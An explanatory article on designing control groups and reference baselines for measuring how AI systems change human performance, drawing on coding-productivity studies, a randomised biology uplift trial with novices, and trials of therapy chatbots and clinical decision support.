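# Choosing control groups and baselines for measuring what an AI system changes

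## What does it mean to say that an AI system changed an outcome?

Researchers who study AI's effects on people often ask what a system adds to what those people could already do. An employer may want to know whether programmers produce more software with an AI assistant. A school may ask whether pupils learn more with an AI tutor, and a government may ask whether a chatbot would bring an amateur closer to making a biological weapon. Answering each question means comparing what happens with the system to the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people over the same period without it. Because the counterfactual did not happen, researchers cannot record it and have to estimate it, usually by observing a control group of other people who work without the system.

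Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes human performance, compared with what the control group has. It can be zero or negative. Organisations use the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, the UK AI Safety Institute applies it to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out, while OpenAI has used it for gains in a model's own performance from one version to the next.

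### Two potential outcomes for one person

Take a programmer and count the software features she finishes in a month. Write Y(1) for the number she would finish with the AI system and Y(0) for the number she would finish in that same month without it. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes, and they define the effect of the system on her as the difference:

Y(1) − Y(0)

If a developer would finish 13 features in a month with the AI system and 12 without it, the system's effect is one feature. But she either has the system that month or doesn't, so we can observe only one of the two numbers. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

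Imbens and Rubin (2010), in *Causality*, accept a comparison of the programmer's output this month with her output last month, before she had the system, as a possible source of evidence but not as a definition of the effect. They treat one person at two different times as two different units, since much else may have changed in between. The programmer may have been given easier work this month, or learned her way around the code. How much this matters depends on what is being studied. Holland contrasts a light switch, which most people would be content to test by flicking it on and off, with a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course and can never spend the same year on the old one. A person learning to work with an AI system is more like the pupil.

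Holland's statistical way out is to give up on the individual and estimate an average over a population. With E standing for "the average over everyone", the average effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The simple rearrangement on the right-hand side makes the research possible, because people who have the system can give information about E[Y(1)] while people who lack it give information about E[Y(0)].

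An average effect may not describe anyone. If a tool saves half of all programmers two hours and slows the other half by two hours, its average effect is zero. Holland points out that when one particular person matters, the average may be irrelevant, however carefully researchers estimate it. A company buying software for thousands of staff can accept this limitation, but someone worried about a single talented attacker has more reason to be uneasy.

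### Why users and non-users make a poor comparison

The cheapest study compares people who chose to use an AI system with people who did not. The raw gap between them mixes two quantities, and a little algebra separates them. The gap is the users' average with the system minus the non-users' average without it:

E[Y(1) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users]

Now subtract and add back what the users would have achieved without the system, E[Y(0) | users]. The gap becomes

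(E[Y(1) | users] − E[Y(0) | users]) + (E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users])

The left-hand bracket is the average effect on the users. The right-hand bracket is the selection bias, which is the difference that would exist between the groups even if the AI system had no effect.

Suppose the programmers at a firm who adopt an AI assistant ship 13 features each and would have shipped 12 without it, while those who decline it ship 8. The observed gap is 13 − 8 = 5. The effect on the adopters is 13 − 12 = 1, and the selection bias is 12 − 8 = 4. A manager who mistakes the gap for the effect will conclude that the assistant raises output by more than 60%, when it raises the adopters' output by about 8%.

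The mistake is easy to make because the 12 is not in anyone's records. The firm sees only the 13 and the 8, and it would see the same numbers if adopters would have shipped 8 on their own (an effect of 5) or 15 (an effect of −2). Collecting the same kind of data from a million programmers would not supply the missing number. Even if the firm knew the 12, it still would not know what the assistant would do for those who declined it.

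Selection bias can also hide a benefit. *The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter of Angrist and Pischke's textbook *Mostly Harmless Econometrics*, uses a 2005 American health survey in which people rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had stayed in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, and those who had not averaged 2.07. It is more likely that ill people go to hospital than that hospitals make people ill. An AI tutor that mostly attracts struggling pupils would look bad for the same reason.

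Among programmers, the bias seems to make AI tools look more effective than they are, because more active programmers are more likely to adopt them. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers as the company introduced AI agents that write and run code on typed instructions. Engineers who had been creating two or more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) a week had 34% higher odds of trying one of these tools, GitHub's Copilot CLI, than engineers who had been creating none. Those who had been creating some, but at most one a week, had 19% higher odds. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026), a paper on developers with disabilities, cites an earlier finding that developers who used AI tools changed more code but had already been more active before the tools became available.

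Murphy-Hill and her co-authors therefore estimated what the adopters would have produced anyway, rather than relying on the raw gap. Their guide was the output of engineers who used neither of the two tools in the study. They concluded that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, but concede that self-selection may still bias the estimate.

### What random assignment fixes

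In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign the system at random. The assignment is unrelated to how productive a programmer is, so the two groups would, on average, have done equally well without the system. In the notation above, E[Y(0)] is the same in both groups, so the selection bias is zero and the observed gap estimates the average effect.

Suppose half of the firm's programmers are the keen type, who ship 12 features unaided, half are the reluctant type, who ship 8, and the assistant adds one feature for everybody. Assigning programmers by coin toss puts about equal shares of both types in each group. The control group averages 10 features and the group with the assistant averages 11, so the gap of 1 matches the assistant's effect. If the assistant instead added three features for the reluctant type and still one for the keen type, the same trial would show a gap of 2. That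 is the correct average effect for the whole firm, but it is not the effect on either type.

Randomisation balances the groups on average, but not in every draw. In a trial of ten people, the keen programmers may all land in one group by chance, though a larger sample makes this unlikely. Randomisation also decides only who is offered the system, and some people will ignore the offer. Many trials therefore report an intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being offered the system, with everyone counted in the group they were assigned to.

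### What it leaves to judgement

A properly randomised trial can still measure something other than what people wanted to know. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, collected accounts of how this happens from people who run such trials. They approached 53 practitioners and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials, with between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants and a median of 110. Six studies focused mainly on biology or biological risk. Three were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons, so the interviews include material that journal readers would miss. The interviews show what difficulties practitioners run into but not how often those difficulties distort results, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company. RAND, the American research institute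 where several of the researchers work, released the paper in March 2026 as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, in a working-paper series that may not have been formally peer reviewed.

Even when researchers assign people to groups at random, they still have to decide what the control group has. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. In an example from Imbens and Rubin, "She got a good job because she went to college" has no clear meaning until somebody specifies what she would have done instead, such as joining the army or an artists' colony. "Without AI" can be just as vague. Some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues heard about limited the control group to basic internet search or to tools without AI, while others gave it human experts or different software.

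Researchers must also decide who takes part. One interviewee who wanted to learn about lawyers recruited law students because lawyers' time costs too much. The problem is worse for studies of misuse, since real attackers do not volunteer and students or professionals have to stand in for them. Randomisation makes the two halves of such a sample comparable with each other, but it does not make the sample resemble lawyers or attackers.

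The simple notation Y(1) and Y(0) assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Imbens and Rubin illustrate the assumption with two people who have headaches and share a room. If one of them doesn't take an aspirin, his complaining may prolong the other's headache. Such indirect effects, called spillovers, may also occur among programmers. One engineer in the Microsoft survey described using the new agents to update documentation and build tools for the whole team. Work of that kind may raise the output of colleagues who never use the agents, and a comparison with those colleagues would then understate what the agents contribute.

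The same assumption requires the treatment to have a single version, which is hard to guarantee when companies update their models without notice. One interviewee saw a model start refusing requests it had previously carried out. If some participants work before an update like that and others after it, the trial has tested two different treatments as if they were one.

Paskov and colleagues sort these problems with three notions of validity that have a long history in social science:

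- Construct validity is the degree to which the parts of a study match the things they stand for. A control group that works as nobody in the real world works any longer weakens it.
- Internal validity is the degree to which the assumptions behind a causal claim hold inside the study. Spillovers threaten it, and so does contamination, when members of a control group use AI that they were supposed to do without.
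- External validity is the degree to which a sound result carries over to other people, settings and outcomes. Law students in the place of lawyers put it in doubt.

Improving one kind of validity often weakens another. A short session in a supervised room keeps contamination low but doesn't much resemble months of real work. Paskov and colleagues leave out a fourth kind from the same tradition, statistical conclusion validity, because their interviewees' difficulties were of other kinds. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* rightly keeps it, since a trial of 20 people may satisfy the other three and still be too small to show whether a system is useful.

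### Control conditions and reference baselines

Much confusion about "without AI" comes from using "baseline" for different things. Paskov and colleagues use "control condition" for the comparison group inside one study and "baseline" for a reference point that helps people interpret results and compare them across studies or over time. They avoid using "baseline" for measurements taken before a study begins. Calling the reference point a "reference baseline" leaves less room for the other meanings.

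Suppose a company tests a new model on people with no training in biology. The control group may search the internet but may not use AI, and the group with the model scores 20 points higher on a test. The size of that gap depends partly on the control condition, which is internet search. To judge whether the gap is alarming, the company could compare the result with a world before capable chatbots existed, or with a world in which free models already give most of the same help. The choice between these two reference baselines can reverse the company's conclusion even though the test scores stay the same. Estimates of marginal risk, the difference in risk between a world with a given model and a chosen reference baseline, depend on the same choice.

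One interviewee compared a moving baseline to the story of the frog in slowly heating water. If evaluators compare each new model only with the previous one, every step looks small and they may miss the total increase. But a fixed baseline eventually describes conditions that no longer exist.

### One question, three estimands

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, and it specifies which effect, on whom, and compared with what. *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for stating results that amounts to a written estimand, with slots for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the human outcome, the counterfactual and the study period. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes further than the evidence.

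The question "Does this model help programmers?" leaves most of those slots empty. In an invented example, researchers run three trials with the same kind of programmer and the same tasks, and only the control condition differs. In each trial, programmers who have the new model finish the tasks in 10 hours on average.

| What the control group has | Hours it needs | Hours with the new model | Time saved |
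|---|---|---|---|
| No coding tools | 20 | 10 | 10 hours |
| Ordinary autocomplete | 16 | 10 | 6 hours |
| Last year's model | 11 | 10 | 1 hour |

All three results are correct, but they have different estimands because each compares the new model with a different baseline. The 10-hour figure compares it with working without any coding assistance, which few workplaces do. A firm whose staff have only autocomplete should use the 6-hour figure when deciding whether to buy the new model. For a firm that already pays for last year's model, the upgrade saves one hour per set of tasks, and the 10-hour figure does not justify paying more for it.

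Comparing published figures requires checking what each study measured and what baseline it used. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported that developers with GitHub Copilot completed a programming task 55.8% faster than a control group without it. The task was to write a small web server in JavaScript. Three years later, Murphy-Hill and colleagues reported a 24% increase in merged pull requests among Microsoft engineers. Those engineers were doing their ordinary jobs over about four months, and they had already had Copilot in their code editors for several years. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that coding tools lost half their value.

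## What may a control group use in a study of help to attackers?

Someone who wants to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network can already use search engines, textbooks and instructional videos. Researchers measuring what an AI system would add must decide which of these their control group may use, and they have no settled convention. Some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested standard bundles of permitted resources for common settings. They also suggested that each study state plainly which technology the AI system is supposed to replace.

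There are at least five options:

| What the control group has | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|
| No tools | What the AI system adds to a person's own memory and skill |
| The internet, without AI | What it adds to ordinary online research |
| "2023-level" online resources | What it adds to the internet as it was before AI spread through it |
| The internet and older AI models | What a new model adds to the AI help people can already get |
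| A human expert | How the system compares with a knowledgeable helper |

If the control group has no tools, almost any source of information will look dangerous. A group given a textbook instead of a chatbot would probably do better than the control group too. Studies of misuse therefore often allow the control group basic internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for how AI companies report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria cover benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for the model itself, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them.

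A company that wants to know what releasing one more model would change can reasonably give the control group older models. But a small difference between the groups is then ambiguous. Suppose people with the new model complete 30% of a set of tasks and people with last year's model complete 28%. AI may be of little use for these tasks, or last year's model may already have provided most of the help. A third group with only the internet would show which explanation is right. If that group completed 10%, AI as a whole would add 20 percentage points, and the new model would account for 2 of them.

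The human expert differs from the other controls because an AI system can do worse than this control and still be alarming. If novices with a chatbot did slightly worse than novices helped by a virologist, the measured uplift would be negative. But few virologists would help an attacker, so a chatbot that was nearly as helpful as one would remove a real obstacle.

Some studies compare AI users with people or machines whose results cannot show how the same users would have done without AI. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a researcher with a background in systems engineering but no hacking experience who solved four of five hacking puzzles with an AI framework called CAI. The comparison group consisted of entrants in a hacking competition, whose skills differed from the researcher's, so their results cannot show how many puzzles the researcher would have solved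 with a search engine alone. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), 41 competitors worked with an AI assistant for 24 hours while autonomous AI agents tackled the same challenges. Comparing their scores helps to show what people add to AI, which is nearly the reverse of uplift.

### Why "internet only" is hard to build

Until recently, researchers could create an internet-only group by telling people not to open a chatbot. That no longer works, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so participants may receive an AI system's answer without asking for it. Many of the pages in the results also contain text produced with AI.

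McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for a control group limited to "2023 level online resources". Researchers can only approximate the internet of 2023 by blocking certain search engines and websites, and the phrase doesn't specify which ones. The date alone doesn't exclude AI, since ChatGPT was already public in 2023. Readers of such a study therefore need to know what the researchers blocked.

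Participants also go home. One of the interviewees in Paskov and colleagues' study drew a contrast with medicine. A patient in the control group of a drug trial usually has no way of getting the drug, while a member of an internet-only group can open a chatbot on a phone that evening. This is contamination, and it makes an AI system look less helpful than it is. Suppose a share *c* of the control group secretly uses equivalent AI, and gains as much from it as other people do. The control group's average is then

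(1 − c) E[Y(0)] + c E[Y(1)]

and subtracting this from E[Y(1)] leaves an observed gap of

(1 − c) (E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)])

If the true effect is 20 points and a quarter of the control group cheats by using the model, the measured effect will be 15 points. In a study of misuse, this underestimate makes a dangerous model look safer.

AI help can also reach the control group indirectly. A participant who has a chatbot may pass on a useful tip to someone who doesn't. McCaslin and colleagues warn particularly about samples drawn from one organisation, where participants may already know one another. In a laboratory, participants can also physically affect one another's results. If one person contaminates a shared work hood, the next user's samples may fail no matter how good the next user's information was.

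### How Active Site built its control group

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to solve these problems in a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The trial offered 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with access to both the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The other 76 had only the internet.

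Participants worked alone on five separate tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless substitutes, and the tasks were never combined into a single project. The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff gave safety training but no technical instruction, so participants had to learn the techniques from whatever their group could look up.

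The control group used laptops and smartphones that the researchers provided. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked every LLM tool the researchers knew of, including the AI summaries on search pages. Participants could still use search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post in them, and they could not use email or messaging apps. The researchers published a list of what they allowed and blocked, with reasons, which is more useful to readers than the phrase "internet only". Ordinary web pages may still have contained AI-written text, so the group may have received a little AI help.

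Hong and colleagues barred both groups from asking other people for help, to simulate a novice who learns without outside help. The ban may have hindered the control group more, because the LLM group could still ask a chatbot. Outside the trial, a stuck novice can post a question on a forum and wait for a reply. If such replies are useful, the trial may overstate what LLMs add to the full internet.

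The LLM group had the same internet access plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked other companies' models. This design tests a user who has several models and can use one to check another's answer. It cannot isolate what any single model contributed, and McCaslin and colleagues note that combining models may not suit a company assessing the risk of its own model.

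All participants took a four-hour course on using LLMs before they learned which group they were in. The course used general examples and did not cover the study's tasks. If only the LLM group had taken it, any biology it happened to teach would have been counted as an effect of the models. Training everyone removes that difference, but it also teaches the control group to use a tool they must then avoid.

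The two groups worked in separate rooms. An independent statistician randomly assigned people to the groups separately for the morning and afternoon sessions, so the groups did not differ in the time of day they worked. Couriers delivered coded samples to the assessors, who did not know which group had produced them.

The participants knew whether they had a chatbot, and several experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues worried that people's expectations of AI could change how they perform. Between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, people without LLMs became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while people with LLMs became less convinced. But the two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout the study, so their reports give no sign that these beliefs changed how hard they worked.

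### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the LLM group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are reasonably consistent with LLMs cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

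The clearest sign of a benefit came from the cell culture task, in which participants had to keep cells alive and growing. In the LLM group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (P = 0.059). The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large in the LLM group's favour if LLMs made no difference. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02).

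Further analyses also suggest that LLMs helped. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the LLM group than of the control group reached 21 of those steps. The steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. An early lead is therefore counted repeatedly, which makes the result weaker evidence than 21 separate leads would be. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished the tasks. The estimate suggests a modest benefit but is also consistent with no benefit.

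The trial also provides little evidence about attackers who take another route. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues made the general point that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways that nobody studied.

### Counting everyone, or only those who kept coming

The figures above are intention-to-treat results. They include all 153 people, and anyone who left early without succeeding counts as a failure. Hong and colleagues also ran a per-protocol analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions or finished all five tasks early.

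| Cell culture task | LLM group | Internet group | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 68.8% (53 of 77) | 55.3% (42 of 76) | 0.059 |
| Per-protocol group | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 0.025 |

The difference between the first and second rows rests on very few people. The restriction removed 13 people from the LLM group (two successes and 11 failures) and 12 from the internet group (two successes and 10 failures). This widened the gap from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points and moved the P value from just above 0.05 to below it.

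Randomisation does not protect the per-protocol comparison, because people stopped attending after they knew their group. A chatbot might, for example, keep discouraged people coming who would otherwise have left. The regular attenders in the two groups would then differ in more than their access to LLMs. Similar numbers left each group, which is mildly reassuring, but they may have left for different reasons. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting the P values for the number of tests, arguing that each task represents a separate skill. One result below 0.05 among several is still weaker evidence than the same result would be alone.

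Attendance is also a poor guide to whether people used the LLMs. The per-protocol rules required only one recorded interaction with the study's tools over the eight weeks, and a web search or a training event counted, so a person could satisfy the rules while hardly using an LLM.

Participants' use over the trial ranged from near zero to 1.4 million tokens, the small chunks of text that LLMs process. They averaged 23 prompts a day, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, and neither were people who uploaded more images. Hong and colleagues read this as evidence against a simple relationship between more use and better results.

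That reading needs some caution, because selection bias could hide a benefit if people who are struggling ask more questions. The estimate was also imprecise. The odds of success rose by a factor of 1.39 for each standard step up in use, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data do not show whether heavy use helped.

### What happened when the control group mostly failed

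Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks. On those assumptions, about 75 people per group would give 90% power. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%, respectively. Both sets of predictions were too high for both groups.

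Only 6.6% of the control group succeeded, which sharply reduced the trial's statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which was close to the effect the researchers had originally planned for.

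The shortfall came from two of the three core tasks. The trial's planners assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would assemble DNA and 42% would produce the virus, but only about 18% and 12% did. For cell culture, 55.3% succeeded, slightly above the assumed 53%. That is one reason the trial is more informative about cell culture than about the whole sequence. To avoid this problem in future, Hong and colleagues suggest running larger pilot studies or giving participants more time to finish.

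### Leaks and new models during the trial

In an exit survey, 65 of the 76 people in the internet group reported never using an AI tool during the study. Two admitted using one once, two admitted using one occasionally (in at most a quarter of sessions), and seven gave no data. Excluding the four who admitted using AI did not change any of the conclusions.

If all seven had cheated as well, the total would be 11 of 76, or about 14%. By the formula above, the measured effect would then be roughly 86% of the true average effect. Contamination on that scale could make the trial miss an effect it would otherwise have barely detected, but it could not hide a large effect on cell culture. The primary outcome is more sensitive to contamination, because only five people in the control group succeeded and even one hidden cheat among them would matter. These estimates rely on participants' own reports,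 and participants had a reason not to admit breaking the rules.

The treatment changed too. The LLM group gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on August 7, with about two weeks of the trial left, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. Paskov and colleagues explain that an update need not spoil the comparison between groups if it reaches all the treated participants at the same time. But it does change the estimand, which here became the effect of access to whatever three companies offered over one summer, mostly before GPT-5. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

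### Remedies and what they cost

The interviewees in Paskov and colleagues' study proposed most of the safeguards that Active Site used. The field is small, so this agreement does not independently confirm that the safeguards work. Hong co-wrote both the interview study and the trial report, and Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial report, also co-wrote the STREAM standard.

Monitoring is the most direct remedy. Active Site recorded the websites and applications that people used on its devices. These records can show whether a participant got around the firewall, but not whether they asked a chatbot at home. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study and discusses how to design others, says that researchers need to observe participants directly while they work, for both safety and data. But an attacker would not normally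 have an observer in the room, and being watched may change how people behave.

Some interviewees would exclude participants caught cheating. But these may be the most determined or desperate members of the control group, so excluding them would make the groups less alike. It is safer to report the result both with and without them, as Hong and colleagues did. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend that researchers say what they did to prevent cheating and describe notable cases.

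An amnesty is a period after the study when participants can admit without penalty that they used AI. It takes little effort and can uncover evening use that no firewall would stop. But it depends on participants being honest and on reaching all of them, including those who left early. Participants may also not know that a page they read came from an AI system.

Researchers can reduce spillovers by recruiting people from different places, so that participants are less likely to know one another, or by scheduling the groups at different times. But different schedules can introduce other differences between the groups, which randomisation was meant to prevent. If the control group works in June and the LLM group in July, the July group may have better weather, more experienced staff or a newer version of the model. Active Site avoided this by using separate rooms, although it could not stop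 people from talking after the session. Isolating participants more thoroughly also makes the study less like a workplace or a group of conspirators, where people constantly trade advice.

Payment is harder to get right. Real attackers may be highly motivated, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend suitable hourly pay with bonuses for reaching milestones. But bonuses also give the control group a reason to cheat. Paskov and colleagues observe that contamination may matter less when participants have little to gain from doing well, but then the results may be weak evidence about determined people. Several interviewees preferred incentives that reward compliance, which reduce the need to catch cheating afterwards.

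*ChatBench* (2025), which studied how people answer benchmark questions with and without a chatbot, offers some evidence on how strong the temptation to look up answers is. The researchers ran one pilot without a bonus for correct answers and one with it. They worried that the bonus would lead people to use Google or ChatGPT. Accuracy in mathematics was only about 3 percentage points higher with the bonus, which they took as a sign that people were trying slightly harder. There were 66 cases where someone replaced a wrong solo answer with a correct one after using the study's chatbot, and in 63 of them the new answer matched the chatbot's.

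The match suggests that people were using the chatbot they were given. It doesn't show whether they looked anything up while answering alone, when cheating would corrupt the control condition. The evidence for that stage is the small overall rise in accuracy. The tasks were short questions and answers, so the result offers little reassurance about a study with larger bonuses and eight weeks of evenings at home.

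Some threats involve teams, and in those cases the usual remedies for spillover remove part of the effect being studied. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* points out that concerns about groups or institutions call for evidence on how groups use AI. If one member of a team asks a chatbot and explains the answer to the others, that explanation is part of the uplift. A trial could measure this by assigning whole teams to work with or without AI and keeping the teams apart. It would need many more people, because 150 participants in teams of five make only 30 teams to compare.

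## What should a control group receive in a study of health, wellbeing or learning?

Researchers who study misuse argue mainly about which sources their control group may consult, because an attacker mostly needs information. A patient or pupil can also benefit from attention, encouragement and extra time. Someone with depression who talks to a chatbot every day gets a routine, regular reminders and a reason to hope, as well as advice. The choice of control group determines which of these benefits researchers count as effects of the AI system.

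In an invented example, people with depression use a therapy chatbot for eight weeks and improve by 9 points on a symptom scale. They would have gained 3 of those points anyway, because people often seek help when they feel unusually bad and then recover somewhat on their own. Reminders and attention add 2 points, hope adds 2, and the content of the conversations adds the last 2. The reported effect depends on the comparison:

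| What the comparison group receives | Its improvement | Reported effect | What the effect contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no comparison group | – | 9 | Everything, including natural recovery |
| Nothing | 3 | 6 | Content, attention and hope |
| A place on a waiting list | 2 | 7 | The same, plus any harm done by waiting |
| Usual care, which the chatbot replaces | 5 | 4 | The whole chatbot package minus the benefit of usual care |
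| A dummy chatbot with the same reminders | 7 | 2 | Content alone |
| A human therapist | 10 | −1 | The difference between two complete treatments |

The dummy chatbot is an active control, which gives people similar time and attention without the ingredient under study. The sums are correct only if the components add up, and they may not, because a hopeful person may use the chatbot more and take in more of its advice.

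Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study of 305 adults who used a mental-health chatbot between May and September 2025, with no comparison group. They tested whether the chatbot was feasible in ordinary use, and a comparison group isn't essential for that. But a study without one cannot show how many of the users who feel better after a few months would have felt better without the chatbot.

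### Therabot and the waiting list

A waiting list controls for natural recovery and lets researchers promise everyone the treatment eventually, which makes it easier to recruit people in distress. Researchers at Dartmouth College used one to test Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, describes a trial of 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Those assigned to Therabot received daily prompts to use it for four weeks, then kept access for another four weeks without prompts. Their symptoms improved more than the waiting-list group's in all three conditions, at four and eight weeks.

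The trial therefore gives good reason to think that the package as a whole helped. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) suitably described the result only as an advantage over a waitlist control. But the package included much more than the chatbot's words. The 95% of the group who used Therabot averaged about six hours of use and 260 messages. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. A waiting list offers no equivalent of the daily prompts or the six hours of conversation.

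Waiting may also do some harm. People who expect free treatment soon may put off seeing a doctor, and people who were hoping for the chatbot may be disappointed. Either would leave the control group worse off than if it had never heard of the trial, making Therabot look more effective.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) also reported that participants could trust and communicate with Therabot to a degree comparable to working with a mental health professional. Testing that claim would require a human comparison group, but the trial did not assign anyone to a professional. On a questionnaire about the bond between client and therapist, Therabot users averaged 3.59, similar to scores from ordinary outpatient therapy. That comparison is open to selection bias, since outpatients may differ in many ways from people who answer a social media advertisement.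 Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health calls for future trials with an active control and with in-person therapy of similar length.

### Hope, effort and blinding

An expectancy effect is a change in someone's results that comes from what they expect a treatment to do. Drug trials control for it by giving both groups identical-looking pills. A therapy chatbot has no equally obvious placebo. If the control group is on a waiting list, its members know they have received nothing, so the measured effect of the chatbot includes any improvement that comes from expecting it to help.

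The problem is worse when participants rate their own health, because grateful people may report feeling better than they do. Exams and laboratory tests are harder to influence this way, but a pupil who believes an AI tutor works may still study more and get a better mark.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that access to AI can increase motivation, and advises researchers to record how long participants work and to report results with and without adjustment for time. But if a tutor helps pupils mainly by getting them to practise for longer, the adjusted result will leave out most of that benefit.

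The same guidelines recommend graders who don't know which group produced the work. Researchers should remove identifying details, shuffle the order and use graders with no other role in the study. These precautions prevent graders' hopes from influencing the results, but participants' expectations can still do so. Paskov and colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide whether expectation is a nuisance to remove or a normal part of using AI. Someone who wants to know how good a model's advice is should treat it as a nuisance. A health service may reasonably count the effect of expectation as a benefit if it lasts after the novelty wears off.

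### Usual care in Nairobi

Usual care is whatever patients or staff would have had without the new system. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, with usual care as the comparison. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician with a warning about a possible serious mistake.

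Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Control clinicians used the same electronic records, and the tool ran silently so that researchers could see which warnings it would have given. This comes close to the placeholder that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends, an identical interface with the AI features switched off. Using the same records system in both groups prevents researchers from crediting AI with the benefits of better record-keeping software.

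A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool or the study, rated notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in treatment errors ran from about 7% to 18%.

However, the AI group received coaching and feedback as well as software. In February, the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, with an interval from −3% to 11%. At the start, clinicians who could see the red warnings left them unresolved about as often as clinicians who couldn't. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions, offered personal coaching and told each clinician in the AI group how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%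 in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the control group.

Korom and colleagues take the stronger results after February as evidence that the coaching worked. The timing fits, but Penda had also made the tool faster, the clinicians had gained experience with it, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. The study also had no group that received similar coaching about common mistakes without AI. Penda can decide whether to keep the tool and the coaching together without such a group. The February figures may be a better guide for a clinic that plans to install the tool without coaching its staff.

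Visits also took longer with AI Consult, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Control clinicians might also have made fewer errors if they had spent another three minutes with each patient. Korom and colleagues found fewer treatment errors in the AI group even among visits of the same length. But the tool affected how long visits lasted, so visits of the same length in the two groups may have involved different kinds of patients.

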